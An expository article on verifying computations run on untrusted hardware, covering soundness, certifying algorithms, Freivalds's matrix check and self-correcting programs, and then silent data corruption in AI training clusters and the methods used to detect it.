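# Verifying computation on untrusted hardware

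## What does it mean to check a computation that another machine ran?

Verifiable computation is the study of how one party can tell whether a machine outside its control ran a program correctly. The problem arises when people rent servers, buy chips from an outside factory, or split a large job among volunteers' home computers.

Suppose a biologist rents a hundred machines for a week to analyse genome data and receives a file of results. Renting on this scale is ordinary. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) put the price of a hundred machines for twelve hours at under $200, so the week would have cost less than $2,800. The paper also explained why the results deserve some suspicion. A cloud provider runs a large, complicated operation that its customers cannot see into, and it may have no strong incentive to get every answer right. A technician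 may have misconfigured a machine, a disk may have corrupted some data, or somebody may have tampered with the run, and the file could look much the same in every case. If the biologist's laptop is about as fast as one of the rented machines, repeating the job on it would take 700 days.

The cluster in this story is the *worker*, the outside machine that runs the program. The laptop is the *checker*, the party or device that decides whether to accept the worker's result. In the literature on proofs, they are the prover and the verifier. A program's *substrate* is the physical system it runs on, whether a cluster or a single chip.

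The checker sends a program p and an input x, and the worker returns an output y, often with some extra evidence. *Completeness* is the property that the checker accepts an honest worker's correct result. *Soundness* is the property that it rejects a wrong result except with a stated small probability. Neither is worth anything alone: a laptop that accepts every file is perfectly complete, and one that rejects every file is perfectly sound. Adapted to this setting, the definitions that Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives are:

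- if y = p(x) and the worker is honest, the checker accepts with probability 1;
- if y ≠ p(x), the checker accepts with probability at most 2^(−λ), whatever the worker does, where λ is a number that sets how strict the check is.

The probability comes from the checker's random choice of questions. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) proves a soundness of 1/2 for its protocol, meaning that a false claim passes one run at most half the time. The chance that it passes forty runs with fresh questions is below one in a trillion.

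Checking must also take less work than running the program, since otherwise the laptop could run it and there would be no reason to rent another machine. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore want a checker whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the input, and only with some power of the logarithm of the length of the computation. Logarithms grow very slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40), so a vastly longer computation should add only a little to the checker's running time. Walfish and Blumberg accept that the worker may have to do more work than the program itself requires in order to provide assurance. They drop the requirement that checking take less work than running the program when the checker could not have run it at all because it uses data private to the worker.

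Every check depends on a *trusted base*, the unchecked parts that must work as assumed for the check to mean anything. For the biologist it includes the laptop's processor and memory, the checking software, and the source of random numbers, because a worker that can predict the questions can prepare false answers to them. The idea of keeping this base very small goes back to Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991). *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* describes one reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers with powerful but unreliable software and untested hardware. Only the checker needs to be trusted in this scheme, and it is small enough to build as a circuit that works for every problem. The scheme drew on Manuel Blum's idea of checking a program's answers as it runs and on interactive proofs, in which random questions expose a false claim, but for about two decades such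 schemes required too much computation to be practical.

### Four claims

Someone who says that a remote computation "was correct" may mean any of these:

- the *output claim*: the answer is right;
- the *program claim*: this particular program produced it;
- the *place-and-time claim*: the program ran on this machine at this time;
- the *exclusivity claim*: nothing else ran.

The output claim can be true even when the program claim is false. Suppose the checker asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and sends a program that adds them one at a time. The worker ignores the program, multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001, halves the product and returns the correct answer, 500,000,500,000. This wouldn't matter to a customer who only wanted the sum, but it would matter to one who was timing the program or had paid for a million additions.

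Babai and colleagues stated that their checker tests the computation as the user specified it, whereas the earlier checkers of Blum and Kannan test whether the program computes the right function, by whatever method. They acknowledged that their choice has a drawback. If the user specifies a test for composite numbers (numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves) as a search for such a divisor, the worker has to find one, which can be extremely hard even though there are much quicker ways to learn that a divisor exists.

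The place-and-time claim is different because it is about an event. A proof that p gives y on input x establishes a mathematical fact, so it is equally good no matter when or where the run took place. A worker could even store the answer with its proof and sell both again. Evidence about a place and a time has to come from something physical, such as a chip that provides *attestation*, a signed statement about which program it has loaded.

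Exclusivity is even harder to check because it means that the machine did nothing else. The cluster that analysed the genomes correctly may also have copied them for another customer, and the copying would leave no trace in the output y.

### A correct run of a wrong program

If the biologist's program counts one chromosome twice, every honest worker will return the same wrong figure, and every sound check of the run will accept it. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes program verification from verifiable computation. Program verification compares a program with a higher-level description of what it should do. Verifiable computation takes the program as given and checks only whether the worker's execution was consistent with it.

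Verifying the program as well would help the biologist, but somebody has to write the higher-level description that the program is checked against. That description can also be wrong, and no method of checking a run will find the mistake. Mathematicians and cryptographers have the same problem with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A blog post on AI-discovered attacks on ciphers, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that such proofs still depend heavily on how someone formulates the theorem, and that judging the formulation often takes a human expert.

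### Random, systematic and deliberate faults

A *random* fault happens by chance and seldom recurs in the same place, such as when a particle of radiation flips a bit in memory. A *systematic* fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, such as when a chip multiplies certain pairs of numbers wrongly or a compiler mistranslates a certain kind of loop. A *deliberate* fault comes from someone who wants the checker to accept a wrong answer and who may know exactly how the check works.

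A method that works well against one cause of wrong answers can be useless against another. Running the job twice and comparing the answers catches nearly all random faults, but two runs on the same defective design will give the same wrong answer. Babai and colleagues raised this objection in 1991. It is stronger in the cloud because, as Walfish and Blumberg observe, machines there often have similar hardware and software, so their failures may not be independent.

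Simple error-detecting codes have a different weakness. A parity bit records whether the number of ones in a block of data is odd or even, so it exposes any single flipped bit, but an attacker can avoid detection by flipping two.

The checker can also audit the computation by recomputing a small random sample of the results. If a job has a million separate outputs and a defect has spoiled a thousand of them, an audit of 1 percent has about a one in 23,000 chance of missing every spoiled output. But if a cheat has altered only the one output that matters, the same audit misses it 99 times in 100. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar situation in volunteer computing, where home computers scan radio data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer need only report that the one interesting stretch of data contains nothing.

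Some faults fit more than one kind. Woodcock and colleagues discuss hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that a third party slips into a chip's design. A Trojan that acts only on certain inputs is deliberate but behaves like a systematic fault, and repeating the run on chips from the same factory will not reveal it.

Mathematical proofs of a run are appealing largely because the checker does not have to anticipate what might go wrong. The method defines correct behaviour and rejects everything else, whether the cause is a failing disk or a thief.

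### The tools

A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, and the useful functions are collision-resistant, meaning that two different inputs with the same hash are hard to find. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than hashes, so a check that relies on a hash is sound only against workers who lack the computing power to find one. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, uses the standard term *argument* for a proof with this limitation, meaning that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist but would take exorbitant computing power to find.

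A worker can use a hash to make a *commitment*. It sends the hash of its data before it learns the checker's questions, and afterwards it cannot change the data without changing the hash. Most fast checks look at only a few randomly chosen places in a long record, so a worker that could rewrite the record after learning the questions would pass every time. If the data should stay secret but are easy to guess, the worker adds a random string before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash each guess and compare the result with the commitment.

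With a plain hash, the checker needs all the data to confirm any part of it, but with a *Merkle tree* it needs only that part and a short list of hashes. The worker cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes those hashes in pairs, continuing until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To reveal one block out of 2^20 (about a million), the worker sends the block and twenty hashes, one for each level of the tree, and the checker recomputes the path up to the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes.

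A signer uses a private key to produce a *digital signature* for a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the key's holder vouched for the data, but not that the data is correct.

A check that relies on signatures also has to trust the signature scheme, which may turn out to be weaker than expected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in production. In December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a warning from US security agencies that AI companies' discoveries affect some cryptographic systems now in use, without posing an immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had separately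 found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. The companies did not name the weak schemes, so anyone whose check depends on an older scheme has reason to plan its replacement.

Most proofs of computation use arithmetic in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules. The whole numbers from 0 to 6 form one if every result wraps around at 7. There 5 + 4 is 2, and 3 × 5 is 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Working systems use far larger primes than 7. Arithmetic in a finite field never needs rounding, so two correct calculations of the same quantity agree exactly.

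Ordinary scientific programs and AI models lack this property. They mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round away the rest, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the operations. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The common 64-bit format keeps about sixteen digits, so the same problem appears when the numbers differ more in size. In that format, 10^16 + 1 + 1 comes to 10^16 when added from the left, and to 10^16 + 2 when the ones are added first.

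A cluster adds millions of numbers by giving a portion to each processor and combining the partial sums, in an order that can depend on which processor finishes first. A program is *bitwise reproducible* if it gives exactly the same bits whenever it runs on the same input, and many parallel programs are not. Two honest workers may therefore return files that differ in their last digits. A checker that requires identical bits will reject some honest workers, which breaks completeness. If it tolerates small differences, a dishonest worker can alter the answer slightly without detection.

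## When is a result cheaper to check than to compute?

A checker can verify some answers without knowing how the worker found them. If the worker reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the checker only has to multiply the two numbers. For large numbers, finding the factors takes far longer than multiplying them.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If the answer is yes, the worker sends the assignment, and the checker substitutes it into the formula. If the answer is no, the worker can send a resolution proof, a chain of simple deductions from the formula to a contradiction, but McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that such a proof may be exponentially long.

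A claim that an answer is the best possible might seem to need a search through all the alternatives, but often it doesn't. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair. Each item takes one day, and there are four days. A table needs two planks, a chair needs one, and there are six planks. If x₁ is the number of tables and x₂ the number of chairs, the workshop wants the largest value of 3x₁ + 2x₂ that satisfies

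- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 (days),
- 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 (planks).

The worker proposes making two tables and two chairs, which earn 10. To show that this is the maximum, it has the checker add the two constraints, which gives 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10. The left side is the plan's earnings, so no plan can earn more than 10.

This is a small *linear program*, a problem of maximising cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where A is a table of numbers and b, c and x are lists of numbers. The evidence is a list u of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint, with uᵀA ≥ cᵀ. In the workshop example, u is (1, 1). Every permitted plan x then satisfies cᵀx ≤ uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb, so a plan that earns exactly uᵀb is optimal. Finding the u that minimises uᵀb is also a linear program, called the *dual* of the original. A difficult theorem guarantees that if both programs have permitted solutions, then some pair x and u satisfies cᵀx = uᵀb.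 The checker doesn't need the theorem to verify a pair it is given.

Commercial solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so their two totals may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe having the solver also report which variables and constraints determine the optimum, so that the checker can recompute both solutions in exact fractions. Only this short check needs exact arithmetic, so the long search can still use faster floating-point numbers.

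### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* takes an input x and returns an answer y with a *witness* w. The checker accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x.

The idea became a principle of software design after a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a program for testing whether a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) is planar, meaning it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The program followed an algorithm with a well-known proof of correctness. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the mistake.

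The program already supplied a layout whenever it answered "planar", but it gave no evidence for a "no". Mehlhorn and Näher changed it to support a "no" by pointing out a part of the graph in which either five points are all joined to one another or three points are each joined to the same three others. Neither form can be drawn without a crossing, and the proof is short. Kuratowski's theorem, which is much harder to prove, states that every non-planar graph contains one of the two. The programmers rely on this theorem to know that the program can always find such evidence, but a user can check the evidence without knowing the theorem.

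Sometimes a small change to an algorithm makes its result easier to check. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46, which is 2. An extended version also returns −9 and 47, which satisfy −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 2 and cannot be larger than 2.

Producing a witness can take the worker extra time. McConnell and colleagues put the slowdown for planarity testing at a factor of two to ten. For testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, the best certifying algorithm they knew of took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while ordinary algorithms take time proportional to the size. The checking program can also be wrong. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes a flaw, found through formal verification,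 in one of LEDA's checkers.

### Freivalds's check

A checker can test some results without any evidence from the worker. Casting out nines, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, is an old example. To check a multiplication, the checker replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, multiplies the remainders, and sees whether the product leaves the same remainder as the claimed answer. For 46 × 23 = 1,058, the remainders of 46 and 23 are 1 and 5, their product is 5, and 1,058 also leaves 5. But 1,085 leaves 5 too, so an answer with its last two digits swapped would pass. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the error, 27, is a multiple of 9.

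Choosing the divisor at random solves this problem, because a given error has only a limited number of prime divisors and a prime drawn from a large enough range will probably expose it. McConnell and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for numbers of up to 1,024 bits, a check using a random prime below 2^33 has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong product.

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds used randomness in a similar way to check products of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The worker receives matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The checker chooses a column r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This is fast because the checker multiplies B by the single column r, then multiplies A by the resulting column, and never computes AB.

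Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the worker returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

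At least half of the possible choices of r catch a wrong product. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say D_jk in row j and column k. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. If all the entries of r except r_k are held fixed, the j-th entry of Dr is a fixed number plus D_jk times r_k. Changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes that entry by D_jk, so at most one of the two values of r_k can make it zero. This holds for any values of the other entries of r, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic.

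Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of missing an error to at most 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. Alternatively, the checker can work in a finite field F and draw the entries of r from the whole field. By the same argument, at most one of the field's |F| elements is then a bad value. *Maverick* (2026) therefore gives at most a 1/|F| chance of missing an error, so a single check is enough when the field is large.

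Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. Checking the result once takes about 3 × 10^8, because the check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, at 10^8 multiplications each. Twenty checks therefore take less than 1 percent of the multiplications needed to compute AB. Checking saves nothing if the job is to multiply a matrix by a single column, because the check would take about as much work as the job.

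How much time checking saves on real chips depends heavily on the size of the matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's H100, a processor used for AI, with ten checks per product. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the checks took 1.06 percent as long as the product. At 1,024 rows and columns they took 185 percent as long, so repeating the multiplication would have been quicker. The chip runs close to full speed on large square matrices, but the check uses narrow ones, for which the chip's speed is limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

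### Predictable vectors and rounding errors

The one-half bound assumes that the worker fixed C before it could learn anything about r. A worker that knows r will be (1, 0) can put any numbers in the second column of C, and repeating the check with the same r will never expose them. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, tried this attack on a scheme that published the seed of its random numbers in advance so that anybody could repeat the check. A product they had corrupted by 50 percent of its overall size passed the check.

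The remedy is to choose the random vector only after the claimed product is fixed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a checking module that fixes the claimed product, then draws its secret random vectors. Alpay and Başaran wanted a check that outsiders could repeat later, so they derived the vector r from a hash of the product C, so that any change to C also changes r.

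Rounding is harder to deal with, because it makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the worker is honest. Alpay and Başaran divided the largest difference by the largest entry of Cr. On their hardware, this ratio was about 0.0002 for correct products in a 16-bit format and about 0.0017 in an 8-bit format. They set the tolerance at three times the largest ratio from correct runs, making it 0.0006 for the 16-bit format. When they flipped one bit in a correct product, the ratio rose to 0.002 and the check rejected it.

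Alpay and Başaran found that, on one chip, a worker that doesn't know r could still hide an error of up to 0.1 percent of the output in the 16-bit format and 0.5 percent in the 8-bit one. Extra checks don't help much. In experiments reported in *Kernel Contracts*, twenty rounds never caught an error half the size of the tolerance and always caught one 1.5 times the tolerance. Whether an error of 0.1 percent matters depends on how the customer will use the output.

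### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, asked how to check an existing program that returns only its answer and no witness. Their *program checker* tests the answer of a program P on one input x, and it may run P on other inputs of its choice. It must meet two conditions:

- if P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability;
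- if P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either. A rejection still reveals that P has a bug.

Their checker for graph isomorphism tests a program P that decides whether two graphs G and H are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the points of G can turn it into H. When P outputs "yes", the checker calls P repeatedly to build the renaming one point at a time, then confirms that it works. When P outputs "no", the checker secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles its point names, and runs P to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G.

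If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin selected G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever way the coin fell, so P can match the coin only half the time. The probability that a false "no" passes twenty rounds is about one in a million. This test comes from the theory of interactive proofs, and it works even if P is designed to deceive the checker.

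### Self-testing and self-correction

For some functions, a program that is usually right can be used to correct its own mistakes. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the method in 1990. Suppose f is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and the program P computes f wrongly on a small share of its inputs. To find f(x), the checker draws r at random and computes P(x + r) − P(r) instead of using P(x).

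For example, let f(x) = 7x in arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and suppose P computes f correctly except at 10, where it returns 0 instead of 70. To find f(10) with r = 25, the checker runs P on 10 + 25 = 35, which gives 43, and on 25, which gives 74. The difference is −31, which wraps around to 70, the correct answer. The method fails only when one of the two inputs is 10, which occurs when r is 0 or 10, two of the 101 possible values.

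In general, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input, although they are not independent. Each query hits a faulty input with probability ε, so the probability that at least one does is at most 2ε. If P is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, each attempt is therefore right at least 98 percent of the time. The checker makes eleven attempts with fresh values of r and takes the most common answer. The correct answer can lose its majority only if at least six attempts go wrong, which has a probability of less than one in 36 million. This bound is the same for every x, including those on which P always fails.

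Real hardware has had rare faults of this kind. Intel's Pentium chip used a division table with five missing entries, and Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculated that the chip would get one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions wrong. That low rate doesn't help someone whose data repeatedly include a pair of numbers the chip divides incorrectly, but random retries would avoid the problem. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against arithmetic errors.

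Correction also works for polynomials, which include products and powers of the inputs. Along a line, a polynomial of degree d (its highest power) is determined by its values at d + 1 points. The checker draws a random line through x, runs P at d + 1 other points on it, and uses the results to work out the value at x. A higher degree requires more points, which gives more chances to hit an input where P is wrong. *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) requires P to be wrong on at most 1/(4(d + 1)) of its inputs, which is 12.5 percent for degree 1 and about 2.3 percent for degree 10.

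All of this assumes that ε is small, which the checker can test by *self-testing*. For a linear function, the checker draws random pairs x and y and counts how often P(x) + P(y) differs from P(x + y). If they differ for a fraction δ of all pairs, and δ is below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction 2δ of its inputs. That might be the wrong linear function, since a program that computes 8x instead of 7x would pass on every pair. The checker therefore also uses the correction method to find the function's value at 1, and confirms that it is 7.

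These guarantees apply to a faulty program that always errs on the same inputs. A dishonest worker could answer every test question correctly and then lie about most of the later ones, and the majority vote would return a wrong answer.

### Problems without a shortcut

Each of these methods depends on special structure in the problem. Freivalds's check uses the rule that (AB)r = A(Br), and the same linearity allows checksums to protect matrix arithmetic. A single nonlinear step can make checking harder. Attention, a central operation in language models, consists of two matrix products separated by softmax, a step that turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Alpay and Başaran note that Freivalds's check covers both products. For the softmax, they confirm that the weights add up to one, but that is weak evidence on its own because 0.9 and 0.1 pass in either order. Their checker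 also recomputes the weights and compares the final output, which gives up much of the saving in computation.

The biologist's genome analysis may have no structure that makes its result easier to check. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* sets aside Freivalds's check as specific to one domain and focuses on methods that work for arbitrary programs but require much more computation from the worker.

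## How often do real chips compute wrongly, and how are the errors caught?

If checking a job's result takes too much computation, the customer has to rely on the chips that run it. Many hardware faults crash the program or raise an error, so somebody notices. In *silent data corruption*, faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, and the program finishes normally.

### Causes

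Radiation causes random errors in healthy chips, but chips with lasting physical faults are the bigger problem in data centres today. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces these faults to defects that factory tests miss, latent defects that appear under stress early in a chip's life, and wear.

A lasting fault may cause errors only some of the time. Some faults hold a wire at 0 or 1 whatever the input, but others only slow a signal down. A chip's circuits record signals at each tick of a clock, and if a signal arrives too late, the circuit records the wrong value. This may happen only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds.

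A faulty chip can be hard to identify. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied faulty GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. They ran the same small training job fifty times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then began corrupting data again a month later.

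### How common the errors are

In 2021 Google and Meta both reported silent corruption in their data centres. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) recounts that Google's team, led by Peter Hochschild, traced it to manufacturing defects in processor cores and found it more often than software engineers expect. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's team, led by Harish Dixit, tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, roughly one in a thousand.

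Newer figures from Google are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data at some point in their lives. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. If each of the biologist's hundred rented machines has one chip, the chance that at least one of those chips has this fault is nearly one in ten. The chance at any given moment is lower, because operators remove the bad chips they find.

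Even a faulty chip computes correctly nearly all the time. The median faulty processor in Google's tests produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. That is still far more often than radiation would cause errors, and such errors occur regularly in jobs that run on thousands of chips.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. In the most recent count, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

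Meta's rate is one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 1.9 million at ByteDance. Meta's count probably leaves out some incidents, because Meta counted interruptions, and only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

Google and ByteDance disagree about why chips compute wrongly. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that worsen during use, and note that chips usually fail long before they are old. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance in *SDCs in the Wild* and blame ageing. Tests before deployment exposed only a quarter of the faults, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. A hidden defect that grows under heavy use would fit both accounts. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Google sends fewer than 10 percent of its detected bad chips back to their makers for analysis,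 and the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of those.

### Training a model on faulty machines

Most experiments on silent corruption inject artificial errors into healthy machines. Ma and colleagues instead obtained fifteen *nodes* (servers with several AI chips each) that a cloud provider had withdrawn for corrupting data. They paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same language model on both.

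This required bitwise reproducible training, so the researchers used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation and confirmed that all their healthy nodes gave identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware. They compared the nodes at three levels, because an early error would otherwise spread and make everything after it look wrong.

In the finest-grained test, the researchers compared the outputs of a healthy node and a faulty one after each block of the model, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy ones. Three of the fifteen faulty nodes showed no errors in this test. On the worst node, an average of 2.9 percent of the values from one type of block were wrong. The errors came in bursts. On one node, the wrong values in a block were off by an average of more than a hundred times the correct value.

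The researchers next measured errors over a whole training step, in which the machine computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust each of the model's weights. They let errors build up within each step, then reset the faulty node's weights to match the healthy node's. The largest error on any node was 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over a whole training run. The *loss*, which measures the model's error on its training data, stayed almost identical on both nodes, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One node made no errors for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. From this they concluded that the errors only push training onto a different path and that the training process itself widens the gap.

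Training can take a different path on a faulty node without producing a worse model. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Their answers differed from those of the healthy node's model no more than if the researchers had just shuffled the training data differently. But the loss jumped suddenly on some nodes. On one, a jump near the end of training left the model with zero accuracy on a test where the healthy node's model scored 91 percent.

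The comparison probably hid some errors, because stopping to compare every block reduces the load on the chips. One node that rarely erred when the researchers compared every block produced a wrong gradient at every step when they compared less often.

### What the errors look like

Software often checks for infinity and "not a number", special values that usually mean a calculation has gone wrong. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how many errors this check would catch. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs. They collected 600 million corrupted values over about three million hours of simulator time.

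Only 1.01 percent of these were infinity or "not a number". About half were zeros, often because a fault in the control circuits had prevented a calculation. The rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and fewer than 40 percent of those had just one flipped bit. Many experiments imitate faults by flipping a single bit, so their results may not carry over to real faults. Tung and colleagues did not simulate the slow-signal faults, but they expect those to produce similar patterns.

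### Error-correcting memory

Richard Hamming published the basic method for repairing stored data in 1950. His code uses several parity bits over overlapping groups of bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit has flipped, which a single parity bit cannot do.

To store the four data bits 1011, the memory puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. It fills positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

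- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 of the stored word 0110011 flips, the word becomes 0110001. The group that starts at position 1 still has an even number of ones, but the groups that start at positions 2 and 4 do not. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the memory flips the sixth bit back.

One more parity bit, computed over the whole word, lets the memory distinguish one flip from two, so it can repair any single flip and report any double flip. Three flips can look like one, so the memory may change the wrong bit and report that it fixed the error.

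These codes protect data only while a machine stores it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that the codes cannot detect an error made during a calculation, because the memory stores the wrong answer with matching parity bits. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between reported memory errors and silent corruption on their faulty GPUs. The GPUs' temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal.

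### Tests with known answers

An operator can screen a machine by running a program whose correct output is known. The cloud provider that worked with Ma and colleagues does this when it installs a node and again when a customer returns one. Its tests include a short training run whose results must match stored results exactly.

Screening catches many bad chips, but far from all. Factories usually have only a few minutes to test each chip. On one Google platform, several days of tests before deployment found 12 percent of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Tests while the machines were in use found 29 percent. Crash records and other suspicious signs revealed another 49 percent, and checks within users' software found the last 10 percent.

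Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests missed over 60 percent of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Some of these chips fail only on particular operations, number formats or ranges of values, which a general test may never use. Others fail so rarely that a test of any practical length would probably miss them. Lei and colleagues ran the chip maker's diagnostic program on eight faulty machines, and it detected two. All eight had passed an earlier screening, so the program would detect a larger share of faulty machines that hadn't been screened.

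### Repeating a training step

If a standard test doesn't trigger the fault, the job that went wrong might. Zheng and colleagues built a system that repeats the suspicious part of a training run:

1. After a warning sign, such as a jump in the loss, the system returns to a saved copy of the model. It splits the cluster into two halves, which repeat the same steps on the same data.
2. It compares hashes of the data that GPUs pass to one another. If the hashes differ, it identifies the group of GPUs at fault, bringing in a third, healthy set of machines if necessary.
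3. It removes that group, and training resumes on the other machines.
4. Away from the main job, it repeats the faulty step beside a healthy group, layer by layer. The first value that differs leads to the defective GPU.

By mid-2026 the system had found 40 defective GPUs. Training could resume within an hour, whereas engineers had previously spent days looking for the cause. The method needs bitwise reproducible training, so the team fixed the order of every addition, including those that combine results from different machines. That slowed training by less than 0.01 percent.

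This system waits for a visible symptom, but most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found never produced one. Their own detector runs continuously. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, so the detector takes a short fingerprint of each version and compares the two. It found 12 of the 18 incidents. Together with the checksums described below, it slowed training by 0.86 percent.

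Other detectors repeat a step only when the numbers look odd. Altenbernd and colleagues check for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates, which adds about 1 percent to the running time. In their tests, artificial faults raised the final loss of a small model from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.50.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the most lasting damage comes from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a language model draws on. An error there barely changes the loss at first, so their detector computes the queries and keys twice. Elsewhere, it looks for a GPU whose numbers grow or shrink differently from those on the other GPUs.

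The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. The share of errors it caught during the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions, depended on how many values each error corrupted:

| Values corrupted | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

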